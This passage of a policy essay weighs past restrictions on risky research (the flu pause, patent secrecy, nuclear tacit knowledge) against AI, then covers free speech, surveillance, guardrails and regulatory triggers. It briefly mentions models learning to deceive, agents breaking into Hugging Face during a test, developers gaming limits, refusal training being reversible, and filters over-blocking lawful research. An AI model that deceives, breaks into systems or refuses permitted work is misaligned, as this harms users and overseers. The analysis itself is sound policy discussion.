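The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. By December 2014 the NIH had let some flu and MERS studies resume (Root, 2014, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*). Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later told the New York Times that the pause had halted 21 projects and that exceptions had allowed ten to continue, five on flu and five on MERS.

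Officials had planned for the pause to last about a year, but it lasted more than three. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended it on 19 December 2017. From then on, a new framework required a special review before the health department funded work that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. *Research Reviews*, from the department's preparedness agency, ASPR, lists only four projects reviewed before the framework ended. Reviewers accepted two, with changes, and rejected the risky parts of the other two.

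The pause had covered both of the accepted projects. While it lasted, the scientists kept the same awards but used the money for other research. The pause probably kept some new viruses from being created for a few years, though it did not alter any existing ones. Nobody seems to have measured its effects as carefully as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, so it is hard to tell how much of the work moved abroad or to private funders.

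A stricter rule has since replaced case-by-case approval. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Under the 2025 order that led to the policy, scientists who break the rules could lose federal life-science grants for five years (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). Some infectious disease experts object that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (Infection Control Today, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026).

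### Secret patents

Under a law of July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and could suspend the patent application for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defence. During the Second World War, technical staff from four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough. The inventor could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal.

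In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied the patent office's secrecy orders by comparing long and short periods of secrecy. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

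Firms moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. Gross studied firms that had held patents before the war and had received at least one order in a given field. After adjusting for prewar records, firms whose wartime applications in the field were all secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than firms with almost none secret. The difference was 67 points among firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents and 22 points among larger firms, though the result for larger firms could be due to chance. Across all the firms, the difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after the government had lifted most of the orders.

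Patent counts can't show whether a firm stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks research itself probably changed, because if firms had only switched to trade secrets, large firms should have reacted more. Some firms also had reason to stay away because a 1951 law kept secrecy orders available in peacetime.

Secrecy also slowed people who would have built on the inventions. Gross compared each secret patent with open ones of the same type and year, among firms without a contract from the main wartime research agency. Relative to the open patents, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited later than secret patents from 1940. The difference appeared in citations from inventions three or four years later and then faded. It seems that a few years of follow-on work were lost but the ideas survived.

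Secrecy may also have reduced sales. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents never reviewed for secrecy appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This is good evidence about what the public knew, but the policy was meant to keep inventions from foreign enemies, and word counts can't show whether spies obtained them.

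Gross is also cautious about the total harm to invention. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, so the overall damage may have been small even though some firms lost a great deal.

### Can a technology lapse?

The government exempted atomic research from the general lifting of orders in 1945. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the well-known argument that a technology can partly disappear if people stop practising it. It draws on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who had designed them.

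Explicit knowledge is what people can record in words or symbols. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, such as a designer's sense of which small change will spoil a bomb. People learn it by working alongside someone who has it. If nuclear weapons designers stop working and train no successors, their judgement will be lost when they die. A country that later wanted the weapons would have the documents but would have to recover the skill by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons would then have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense.

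The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

A more recent case fits the argument well. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. It had last made the material in the 1980s, kept few records of the process, and lost nearly all the staff who understood it. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had spent $69 million on the problem. Engineers eventually found that the new process removed an impurity that had been essential to the original material, though the original workers had never known it mattered.

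Fogbank also shows the limits of the argument, because the engineers succeeded within a few years. Unlike the inventors, people who reinvent something know that it is possible, and they may have documents, better computers and surviving examples to study.

In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much a newcomer would need to be taught. It asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within about three years they had a design that experts considered credible. They never had to build it, so the exercise is better evidence about design than about the engineering skills that Los Alamos had lacked.

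Another objection is that skill may not be the main obstacle. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists, money and a test site among the things a country needs for a bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test a copy until 1949. Missing skills may have slowed it down, but it also had to build a reactor to make the plutonium, and that reactor started up only in 1948.

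It seems that a lapse in skill would delay a country that had the materials but would not stop it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means taking apart a whole network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and that the loss of tacit knowledge is only one part of this.

### How far the cases apply to AI

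Furman and colleagues counted citations, and Gross counted patents and words. None of these studies measured danger, which is the main concern of people who propose to halt AI research. Their results are good evidence about what was lost because of restrictions and where research went, but they can't show how many accidents or attacks a restriction prevented.

The NIH could steer biologists because it paid most of them, whereas private companies pay for most of the work on leading AI models. Cutting federal grants for AI research would therefore mainly burden universities. If the restrictions on stem cell research are any guide, poorer universities would be burdened most, and some of their researchers would look for partners in industry or abroad.

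Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so they could agree to a moratorium more easily than thousands of researchers could. But they would be giving up revenue and a possible lead over rivals, whereas the signatories of the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium gave up a few months of experiments at a time when gene cloning had no practical applications. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Restraint without inspections seems to have worked among biologists who had little to gain from cheating, but it failed with a state that thought it could gain a great deal.

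Wartime secrecy worked partly because inventors brought their work to the Patent Office, which could then restrict it. An AI company can protect a training method by telling nobody, so officials might not learn there was anything to restrict. Secrecy also fails when someone else makes the same discovery, as in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

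The argument about tacit knowledge only partly applies to AI. Engineers learn from experience which data to use and how to rescue a failing training run, and a 20-year halt would probably erode those skills. But existing models would still work, and copying one takes none of the skill that went into training it. By contrast, a country that owns a nuclear bomb can't copy it without plutonium, factories and people who know how to use both.

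Models that can do AI research weaken the argument further. Much of a researcher's skill is tacit, but a model that has learned to do the same work stores the ability in its weights, which anyone with access can copy. Even if every AI engineer changed careers tomorrow, someone with such a model and enough chips could use it to do AI research decades later. Its training would not cover newer hardware, and some methods would still have to be reinvented. But a plan that relied on people losing these skills would also require deleting the models or keeping control of the chips.

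Biological containment has no close counterpart in AI so far. The weakened *E. coli* could barely survive outside the laboratory, and it could not look for a way out. Refusal training also changes the model itself, but anyone with the weights can reverse it.

Automation could also change what a restriction on biology achieves. The 2014 pause did not apply to computer studies of viruses unless they involved work with the actual viruses. The 2026 policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biology either, although the White House will convene a group to monitor it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If AI models came to do most virus design, a pause like the one in 2014 would apply only when somebody tried to make a virus.

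## Whose freedom is limited when the stated target is a technology?

When a government restricts chips or models, people may think of a safety standard for machines and not ask who will lose the freedom to study, publish, trade or use a computer as they like. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI researcher David Krueger, the writer Henri Mattila argues that the technical language of such proposals hides "extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise".

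The American order of June 2026, which blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without changing the models themselves, gives this charge some support. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department's letter covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, so permission to use the models depended on citizenship. Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time and withdrew both models from everyone. Legion LegalTech, a startup with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called "existential" harm.

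Impersonal wording can still make clear who is restricted. When a city bans lead paint, people understand that builders can no longer use it. The wording becomes a problem when it keeps people from noticing a burden they would object to. For example, MIRI's draft treaty is mostly about chips and training runs, but it would also forbid some specialists to pursue certain ideas or tell anyone about them.

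### Is code speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. If a program counts as speech, a restriction on the program is legally a restriction on the people who want to publish or read it, however the legislature describes it.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption as a munition, and the State Department refused to let Bernstein share the program's source code or a paper describing it. Bernstein said that officials were controlling what he could tell other mathematicians, though they could say that they were controlling a weapon.

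A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed with him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The judges thought that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they could rule, and it let Bernstein post his work. The best-known ruling on code as speech therefore has no legal force, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

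Other courts adopted its reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But a programmer can lose even when a court treats code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

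A February 2026 ruling gives programmers less protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it said too little in its complaint about what its files expressed. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, 2026) reports that the court also set out a new five-factor test for such cases. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August,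 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected without any further sign of expression.

### Weights, training runs and papers

A model's weights have a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. They are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and Rozenshtein argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine, like object code. He borrows legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply to *Junger*, which is that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but this doesn't make padlocks speech. Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, classify sharing weights as conduct.

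Their opponents start with the people who use the model. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on two established rights: Americans' right to receive information from any source, and publishers' right to editorial control, which Barthold extends to a developer's choice of training data, alignment aims and guardrails. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as AI models.

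The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game by calling it object code. But he notes that most people don't need the weights, because they use models that run on a company's computers. This makes the users' rights argument stronger against the June order, which cut people off from the models, than against a rule that stops a company from publishing its weights.

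No court seems to have decided whether a model is speech. Anthropic came close to raising the question when it sued over the Pentagon's sanctions against it. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models, and Anthropic had refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Reason (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed First Amendment protection for its usage policy in its complaint. But according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, the judge who temporarily blocked the sanctions relied on the company's public criticism of the government, which is speech whether or not the critic makes AI.

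A cap on training runs is probably safer from a free speech challenge than any of these measures. Mark and Scher say the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware, and a cap would let people write and publish whatever training algorithms they liked. The cap would also apply regardless of the model's subject matter. American courts call such a law content-neutral and ask only whether it is substantially related to an important government interest. A law that targets particular topics must meet a much stricter test.

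A rule about materials can still restrict speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press and its exemptions left only a few large newspapers paying it. Judges might well find the case similar if a government chose a training threshold to target one company it disliked.

Research papers have the strongest protection. An order that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards, is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that the government can stop a publication only if publishing it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They expect a scheme for classifying AI research to face this test, and doubt that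 speculative risks would meet it.

The government has won such a case once, in 1979, when a federal judge forbade the magazine The Progressive to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

A working method for breaking common encryption, like those OpenAI and Anthropic are now keeping secret, might persuade a judge in the same way. A paper on training models with half the computing power, which is the kind the draft treaty would restrict, would be a much harder case. Scher, who co-wrote both the treaty and the legal analysis, has in effect identified one of the treaty's main obstacles in the United States. Courts have said less about whether the First Amendment protects doing an experiment, so they might uphold a ban on the research itself even where they would strike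 down a ban on describing it.

Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when people need official permission to speak: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. By analogy, a court might accept a limit on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The June order looks harder to defend. EFF complained that the government imposed it unilaterally and without clear and fair standards, while other models with similar abilities faced only voluntary testing.

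### Would a ban require a surveillance state?

Some critics who would accept a narrow rule about publication still worry about how a government would enforce a research ban. The government would have to find out who was doing forbidden work, and it could keep that power after the danger had passed or use it for other purposes.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would add little to their power. They also argue that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They say that if governments acted now, while advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, the ban need not intrude on the average person any more than nuclear controls do. Their ban would also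 apply to governments.

This argument is persuasive about the average person, but a government enforcing a research ban would watch specialists. Most people hardly noticed American nuclear controls, but the controls were very intrusive for physicists, who needed security clearances and could lose their careers if they lost their clearances, as Robert Oppenheimer did in 1954. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear research is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The number of banned technologies is also a poor measure of how much power each ban requires. A ban on chemical weapons that relies on inspecting factories gives a government less power over people than a ban on ideas that relies on questioning scientists.

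Scher and colleagues concede more, acknowledging that a government could abuse powers to control AI infrastructure centrally, monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys the company, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of unrivalled economic and military power. They also suggest safeguards, including control shared among several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

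The comparison works only for someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. A reader who doubts either point would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent an unlikely concentration of private power. Scher and colleagues also mention that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of its own people. The treaty would therefore not be completely new, but that is unlikely to reassure someone who fears abuse.

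Krueger gives Mattila a different answer, arguing that restricting hardware can avoid limiting people's freedom. He would get rid of the giant AI data centres, the recent chips and the advanced methods for making them, and leave consumer electronics alone. When Mattila asked whether governments could instead require a human to make certain decisions, Krueger replied that this would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because AI is software that people can run on their own computers.

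In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a related suggestion in response to Bostrom, which is to map possible technologies in advance so that societies can avoid the dangerous ones and rely less on policing. He warns that repression can itself produce people who want to destroy civilisation, and names the effect after an astrophysicist in a Liu Cixin novel who turns against humanity after being persecuted. If he is right, heavy surveillance of researchers could create some of the danger it was meant to prevent. But avoiding a technology still means that someone tells researchers what not to develop, and a map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone looking for such a technology.

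### When disobedience becomes impossible

Lucy worries more about measures that need no police. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital can decide to break the speed limit and explain why to a judge, but a car that cannot exceed the limit removes that choice.

Lucy imagines a country that replaces much of its private law with technology overnight. Contracts execute automatically on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Geofences, or electronic boundaries, keep people off one another's property. Infallible self-driving cars and robot surgeons end negligence claims, and a tamper-proof register settles who owns what. People no longer choose to keep their contracts or to stay off others' property, because they can't do otherwise. Lucy thinks that if nothing else changed, people would have less agency, meaning less scope to understand their situation, deliberate about it and act.

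He considers three replies:

- People freed from tedious decisions might exercise their agency in more fulfilling ways. Lucy agrees that this could happen but doubts it, because the companies building such systems have shown little respect for their users' agency.
- The agency might move from people to machines, so that the total stays the same. Lucy accepts that machines can be agents in a thin sense. But he regards them as tools, valuable only for what they do for others, so the move would still be a loss.
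- Agency might not be something anyone can count. Lucy answers by adapting a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter devised for measuring freedom.

The method counts kinds of action that a person could perform together. Several descriptions of one bodily movement count as one action, so a man who tenses his finger, fires a gun and kills someone has acted once. A person's overall freedom is F ÷ (F + U), where F is the number of actions the person is free to perform and U is the number that other people prevent.

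In Lucy's example, I can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from Z's premises and drink it, and walk away. You can walk down the street and walk away, but a geofence keeps you from the juice. I can do all three actions, so my score is 1. You can do two of the three, so yours is about 0.67. Lucy concludes that I have more freedom than you and one more opportunity for agency.

Some people will not regret that you lost a chance to steal some juice. Lucy sees this problem and says the loss matters only if agency has some value even when people use it badly.

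A guardrail can block lawful research by mistake. Suppose a virologist wants to design a test for a new strain of flu and can get help from an AI model, ask a colleague or do the analysis by hand. A law against using AI to make weapons leaves all three options open, for a score of 1. If a filter mistakes the request for weapons research and blocks it, two of the three remain and the score falls to 0.67. The score falls by the same amount when the filter blocks a terrorist who asks how to make flu deadlier and has the same two alternatives.

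The count therefore shows that the virologist has lost something, but not why that loss matters more than the terrorist's. Under the law, the virologist could have read the rule, decided that it did not cover a diagnostic test, gone ahead and defended the decision later. With the filter, the virologist's judgement makes no difference. The count also leaves out decisions not to act, which Carter excludes because they have no definite place and time, even though someone who is tempted to misuse a model but decides to obey the law has exercised agency. Counting measures options fairly well but misses much of what Lucy values about rules.

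One could object that refusing to help the virologist doesn't limit the virologist's freedom. If the company chose the filter, it was using its own freedom, which Barthold would call editorial control. If a law required the filter, the government has limited both the company and the virologist, and saying that it only regulated the model would omit them both. But even a voluntary filter can leave the virologist with few alternatives if every leading company adopts a similar one.

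### Three burdens compared

Lucy's argument is stronger against guardrails than against a research ban, because a researcher can break a law and challenge it in court. The surveillance objection applies mainly to the research ban. Comparing who bears the burdens helps weigh the two concerns.

| | Chip control | Research ban | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips | The draft treaty's ban on some AI research | A filter on a popular chatbot |
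| People directly affected | Owners of more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Millions of users, but mostly those in fields such as biology and cybersecurity |
| Severity | They must move the chips, accept inspections and give up large training runs | They must abandon a line of work, answer officials' questions and perhaps face prosecution | Usually a lost answer, occasionally a delayed project |
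| Possibility of appeal | A regulator or a court, if national law provides for it | A court, though secret evidence may make this difficult | Usually only the company |

As an invented example, suppose 100 million people each send a chatbot 500 requests a year, and its filter wrongly blocks one in 10,000. That makes 5 million mistakes a year. If each one wastes two minutes, the total is about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours each. If a research ban made 20,000 specialists spend a year retraining, they would lose 20,000 working years, about 240 times as much. The totals would be similar only if the filter made far more mistakes or each mistake wasted far more time.

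Adding up hours counts two minutes wasted by a student the same as a two-minute delay in responding to an outbreak. It also leaves out how the mistakes are distributed. If the filter almost never interrupts poets but blocks one virologist's work every week, the average is a poor measure of its effect on the virologist.

Guardrails are the hardest of these restrictions to appeal. Legion could sue because a government had issued an order. A user whose request is blocked may not even learn what the filter was meant to detect, and a company that chose its own filter can usually refuse to discuss it. Human review would fix much of this at modest cost, at least for researchers who can show who they are and what they are working on. A research ban can be formally appealed, but someone who wants to test it by publishing may have to risk prison first.

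Chip controls directly affect fewer people than guardrails do, and usually burden each of them less than a research ban would. But a strict chip control or a research ban would also deprive everyone else of better models. A patient who would have benefited from a drug that such a model helped discover cannot appeal the restriction, because nobody can know who that patient is.

### When the impersonal description is fair

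What an official has to find out to enforce a measure helps show whether it acts on technology or on people. An inspector enforcing a limit on large clusters has to know where the chips are and what they are computing, but not the owners' nationality, opinions or conversations with colleagues. It is fair to call this limit a restriction on chips, as long as its supporters also mention its effects on the owners and the people who would have used the models.

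To enforce a research ban, officials have to find out what particular people are working on and what they tell one another. Calling the ban a restriction on technology leaves out this scrutiny of people, which is what the public would most want to debate. The June order also restricts people, because Anthropic could not carry it out without knowing its users' citizenship.

A company that adds a guardrail to its AI system is literally correct to say it has restricted its product, but the software has to examine what users ask. The description is fair if users can learn roughly what the limits are and get mistakes corrected. If they can do neither, the description obscures the company's decision about what users may do.

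Whose freedom a restriction limits can also change over time. If algorithms ever improved so much that enforcing a chip limit required inspecting what people run on their home computers, calling it a restriction on chips would be misleading, even if the law's wording had not changed.

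## Should a rule be triggered by a model, a use or a company?

Every restriction on AI needs a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. American lawmakers and lobbyists have mostly argued about three: a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it; what somebody uses the model for; and a feature of the company that develops it, such as its spending. Under any of these, people and organisations (and perhaps AI agents one day) are still the ones who have to obey the rule. But the trigger determines which of them have to comply, what officials must find out about them and how easily they can avoid the rule.

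### Artefacts, actors and activities

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, trace the legal problems that new technology creates to artefacts, actors and activities. A health app is an artefact, and it may be unclear who owns the data it produces. Armed groups are actors, and modern weapons and communications give them powers that international law long assumed only states had. Flying a drone over a neighbour's garden day after day is an activity, and trespass law may not forbid it, although it forbids landing the drone on the lawn. Crootof and Ard use these categories to sort legal uncertainties, but the categories also match the three triggers, because a model is an artefact, a use is an activity and a company is an actor.

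They also point out that most existing law applies to most new technology. For example, someone who invents a new device is still liable for hitting another person with it. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in 2013 that "technology" is seldom the right target for regulation, because people can often cause the same harm by other means and a rule that names one technology soon becomes outdated. On this view, lawmakers should look instead for what has changed, such as things people can now do that existing law did not foresee.

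Cheating someone with a cloned voice on the telephone is much like cheating them with a forged letter, so a law against fraud hardly needs an AI version. This argument has less force against a halt to AI research, because supporters of a halt fear something that could not happen without AI. Even then, the rule need not define the dangerous system, since a rule about companies might prevent the same harm.

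### Uses and conduct

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, wants rules about how AI is used. Perault (2025) makes the firm's case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Perault argues that someone who attacks a person with a hammer is liable, but no special law governs how hammers are made. Similarly, the laws that encouraged the early internet put no burden on TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data. Perault also argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to rules about development while a startup can't, so such rules would leave consumers with fewer products.

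The history is selective, since governments also regulate how manufacturers make cars, aircraft and drugs. The car standards seem to have saved many lives. A hammer is safe enough to sell to anybody, and the dispute over AI is largely about whether the most capable models are too.

Rules about use can also burden far more people than rules about development. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

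Critics of use-based rules mainly object that some of the worst risks arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably won't be able to detect this and may be the ones it deceives. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them. A drafter could count testing as a use, but the rule would then apply to the developer, which supporters of use-based rules want to avoid.

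Dean Ball had earlier distinguished rules about use from rules about conduct, which prohibit an act such as fraud whatever tools the person used. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball (2024) took an example from GPT-4o's launch, when an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and the model guessed his mood. The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball objected that anyone may lawfully guess a colleague's mood by looking at them, so it makes little sense to forbid ChatGPT to do it.

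This example is weaker than it looks, because software could study the faces of 5,000 employees all day and a manager couldn't. Something harmless on a small scale may be worth banning once a machine can do it to everyone. Ball's more general point is stronger, which is that legislators who regulate uses have to foresee them, while standards of conduct change slowly.

Sam Hammond, whose list of theses about AI had prompted the essay, replied that a preference for conduct rules has little bearing on whether governments should use computing power to decide which laboratories to oversee. Conduct rules also tend to work after the harm, through a prosecution or a lawsuit, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and that liability alone will not ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with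 approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Models

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, is the best-known American attempt at a rule triggered by a model. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

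A rule triggered by the size of a training run requires nothing of users. Developers can estimate a run's size before starting it, and very few can afford one large enough to trigger the rule. Mowshowitz, whom Ball quotes, argued that a laboratory can deal with this kind of rule by itself and leave everyone else free, while rules about use require somebody to check what everybody does.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as larger ones. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a good example of such a model, o1-mini, alongside an early version of the larger o1. Both models reason before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, though it was far smaller than o1 and almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

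A rough calculation supports Ball and Ramakrishnan. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model) and each token (a fragment of a word in the training data). They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure may be wrong. At that size, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹), or about 170 trillion, tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released the same year, on about 15 trillion. The rule does not suit o1-mini's extra training in reasoning very well, but the gap is more than tenfold.

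A threshold based on training compute leaves out the computing a model uses after training. Models like o1 do better when they use more computing to produce an answer, so two companies could run identical models and get very different results because one pays for more of it. A company could also run hundreds of small models as a team, and none of them would reach the threshold.

Even the operations in training are hard to count. Suppose a run fails after 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and engineers restart it from a copy saved at 4 × 10²⁵ and finish at 9 × 10²⁵. The finished model is the product of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold, but the company's chips performed 1.1 × 10²⁶, above it. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data. If a covered model generated a more efficient design, they would have to decide whether a smaller model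 built to that design was covered too. States could easily answer these questions differently.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but that developers could game it. They suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Pachocki listed other problems, including the difficulty of comparing scores across laboratories.

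A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities. This seems like a serious problem, because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

The o1-mini example is strong evidence against applying a threshold to each model separately, but weaker evidence against using one to identify which developers to regulate. If training one model above 10²⁶ operations gave a company duties covering all its work, those duties would also cover its small models.

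### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and let features of the company itself trigger the rule. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Some supporters of company-based rules compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company could cause harm without releasing a dangerous model. It might let spies steal a training method or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also own a capable agent that has no information about biological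 weapons and a weak model that has a good deal, which would be dangerous if used together.

A company's accounts change more slowly than its models, and legislators understand them better. The obvious way to evade a rule based on company spending is to split a $1.5 billion budget between two subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. The definitions in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), a federal proposal, similarly cover control through an intermediary.

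The harder objection is that dangerous models may become cheap. If the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier years, a capability that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. A company could then build it without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure.

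The company seems to be the best of the three triggers for a rule about research, at least while frontier research remains expensive. An official can identify the companies from their financial accounts without having to ask what each researcher is thinking about.

### Addressees and triggers in current rules

Existing rules combine the three approaches. The table lists separately whom each rule is addressed to and what triggers it, for the main European and American examples and one proposal.

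| Rule | Addressee | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain AI practices | Suppliers and users of AI systems | What the system does and where, such as inferring emotions at work |
| EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | The model's provider | The model's capabilities, presumed high above 10²⁵ operations |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Member states, and firms that take part | For a firm, admission under an agreed plan |
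| California's SB 53 | Developers | A model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| White House Accord | Six companies, without legal force | Their signatures |
| Amodei's testing proposal | Developers | A model above a threshold of computing power |

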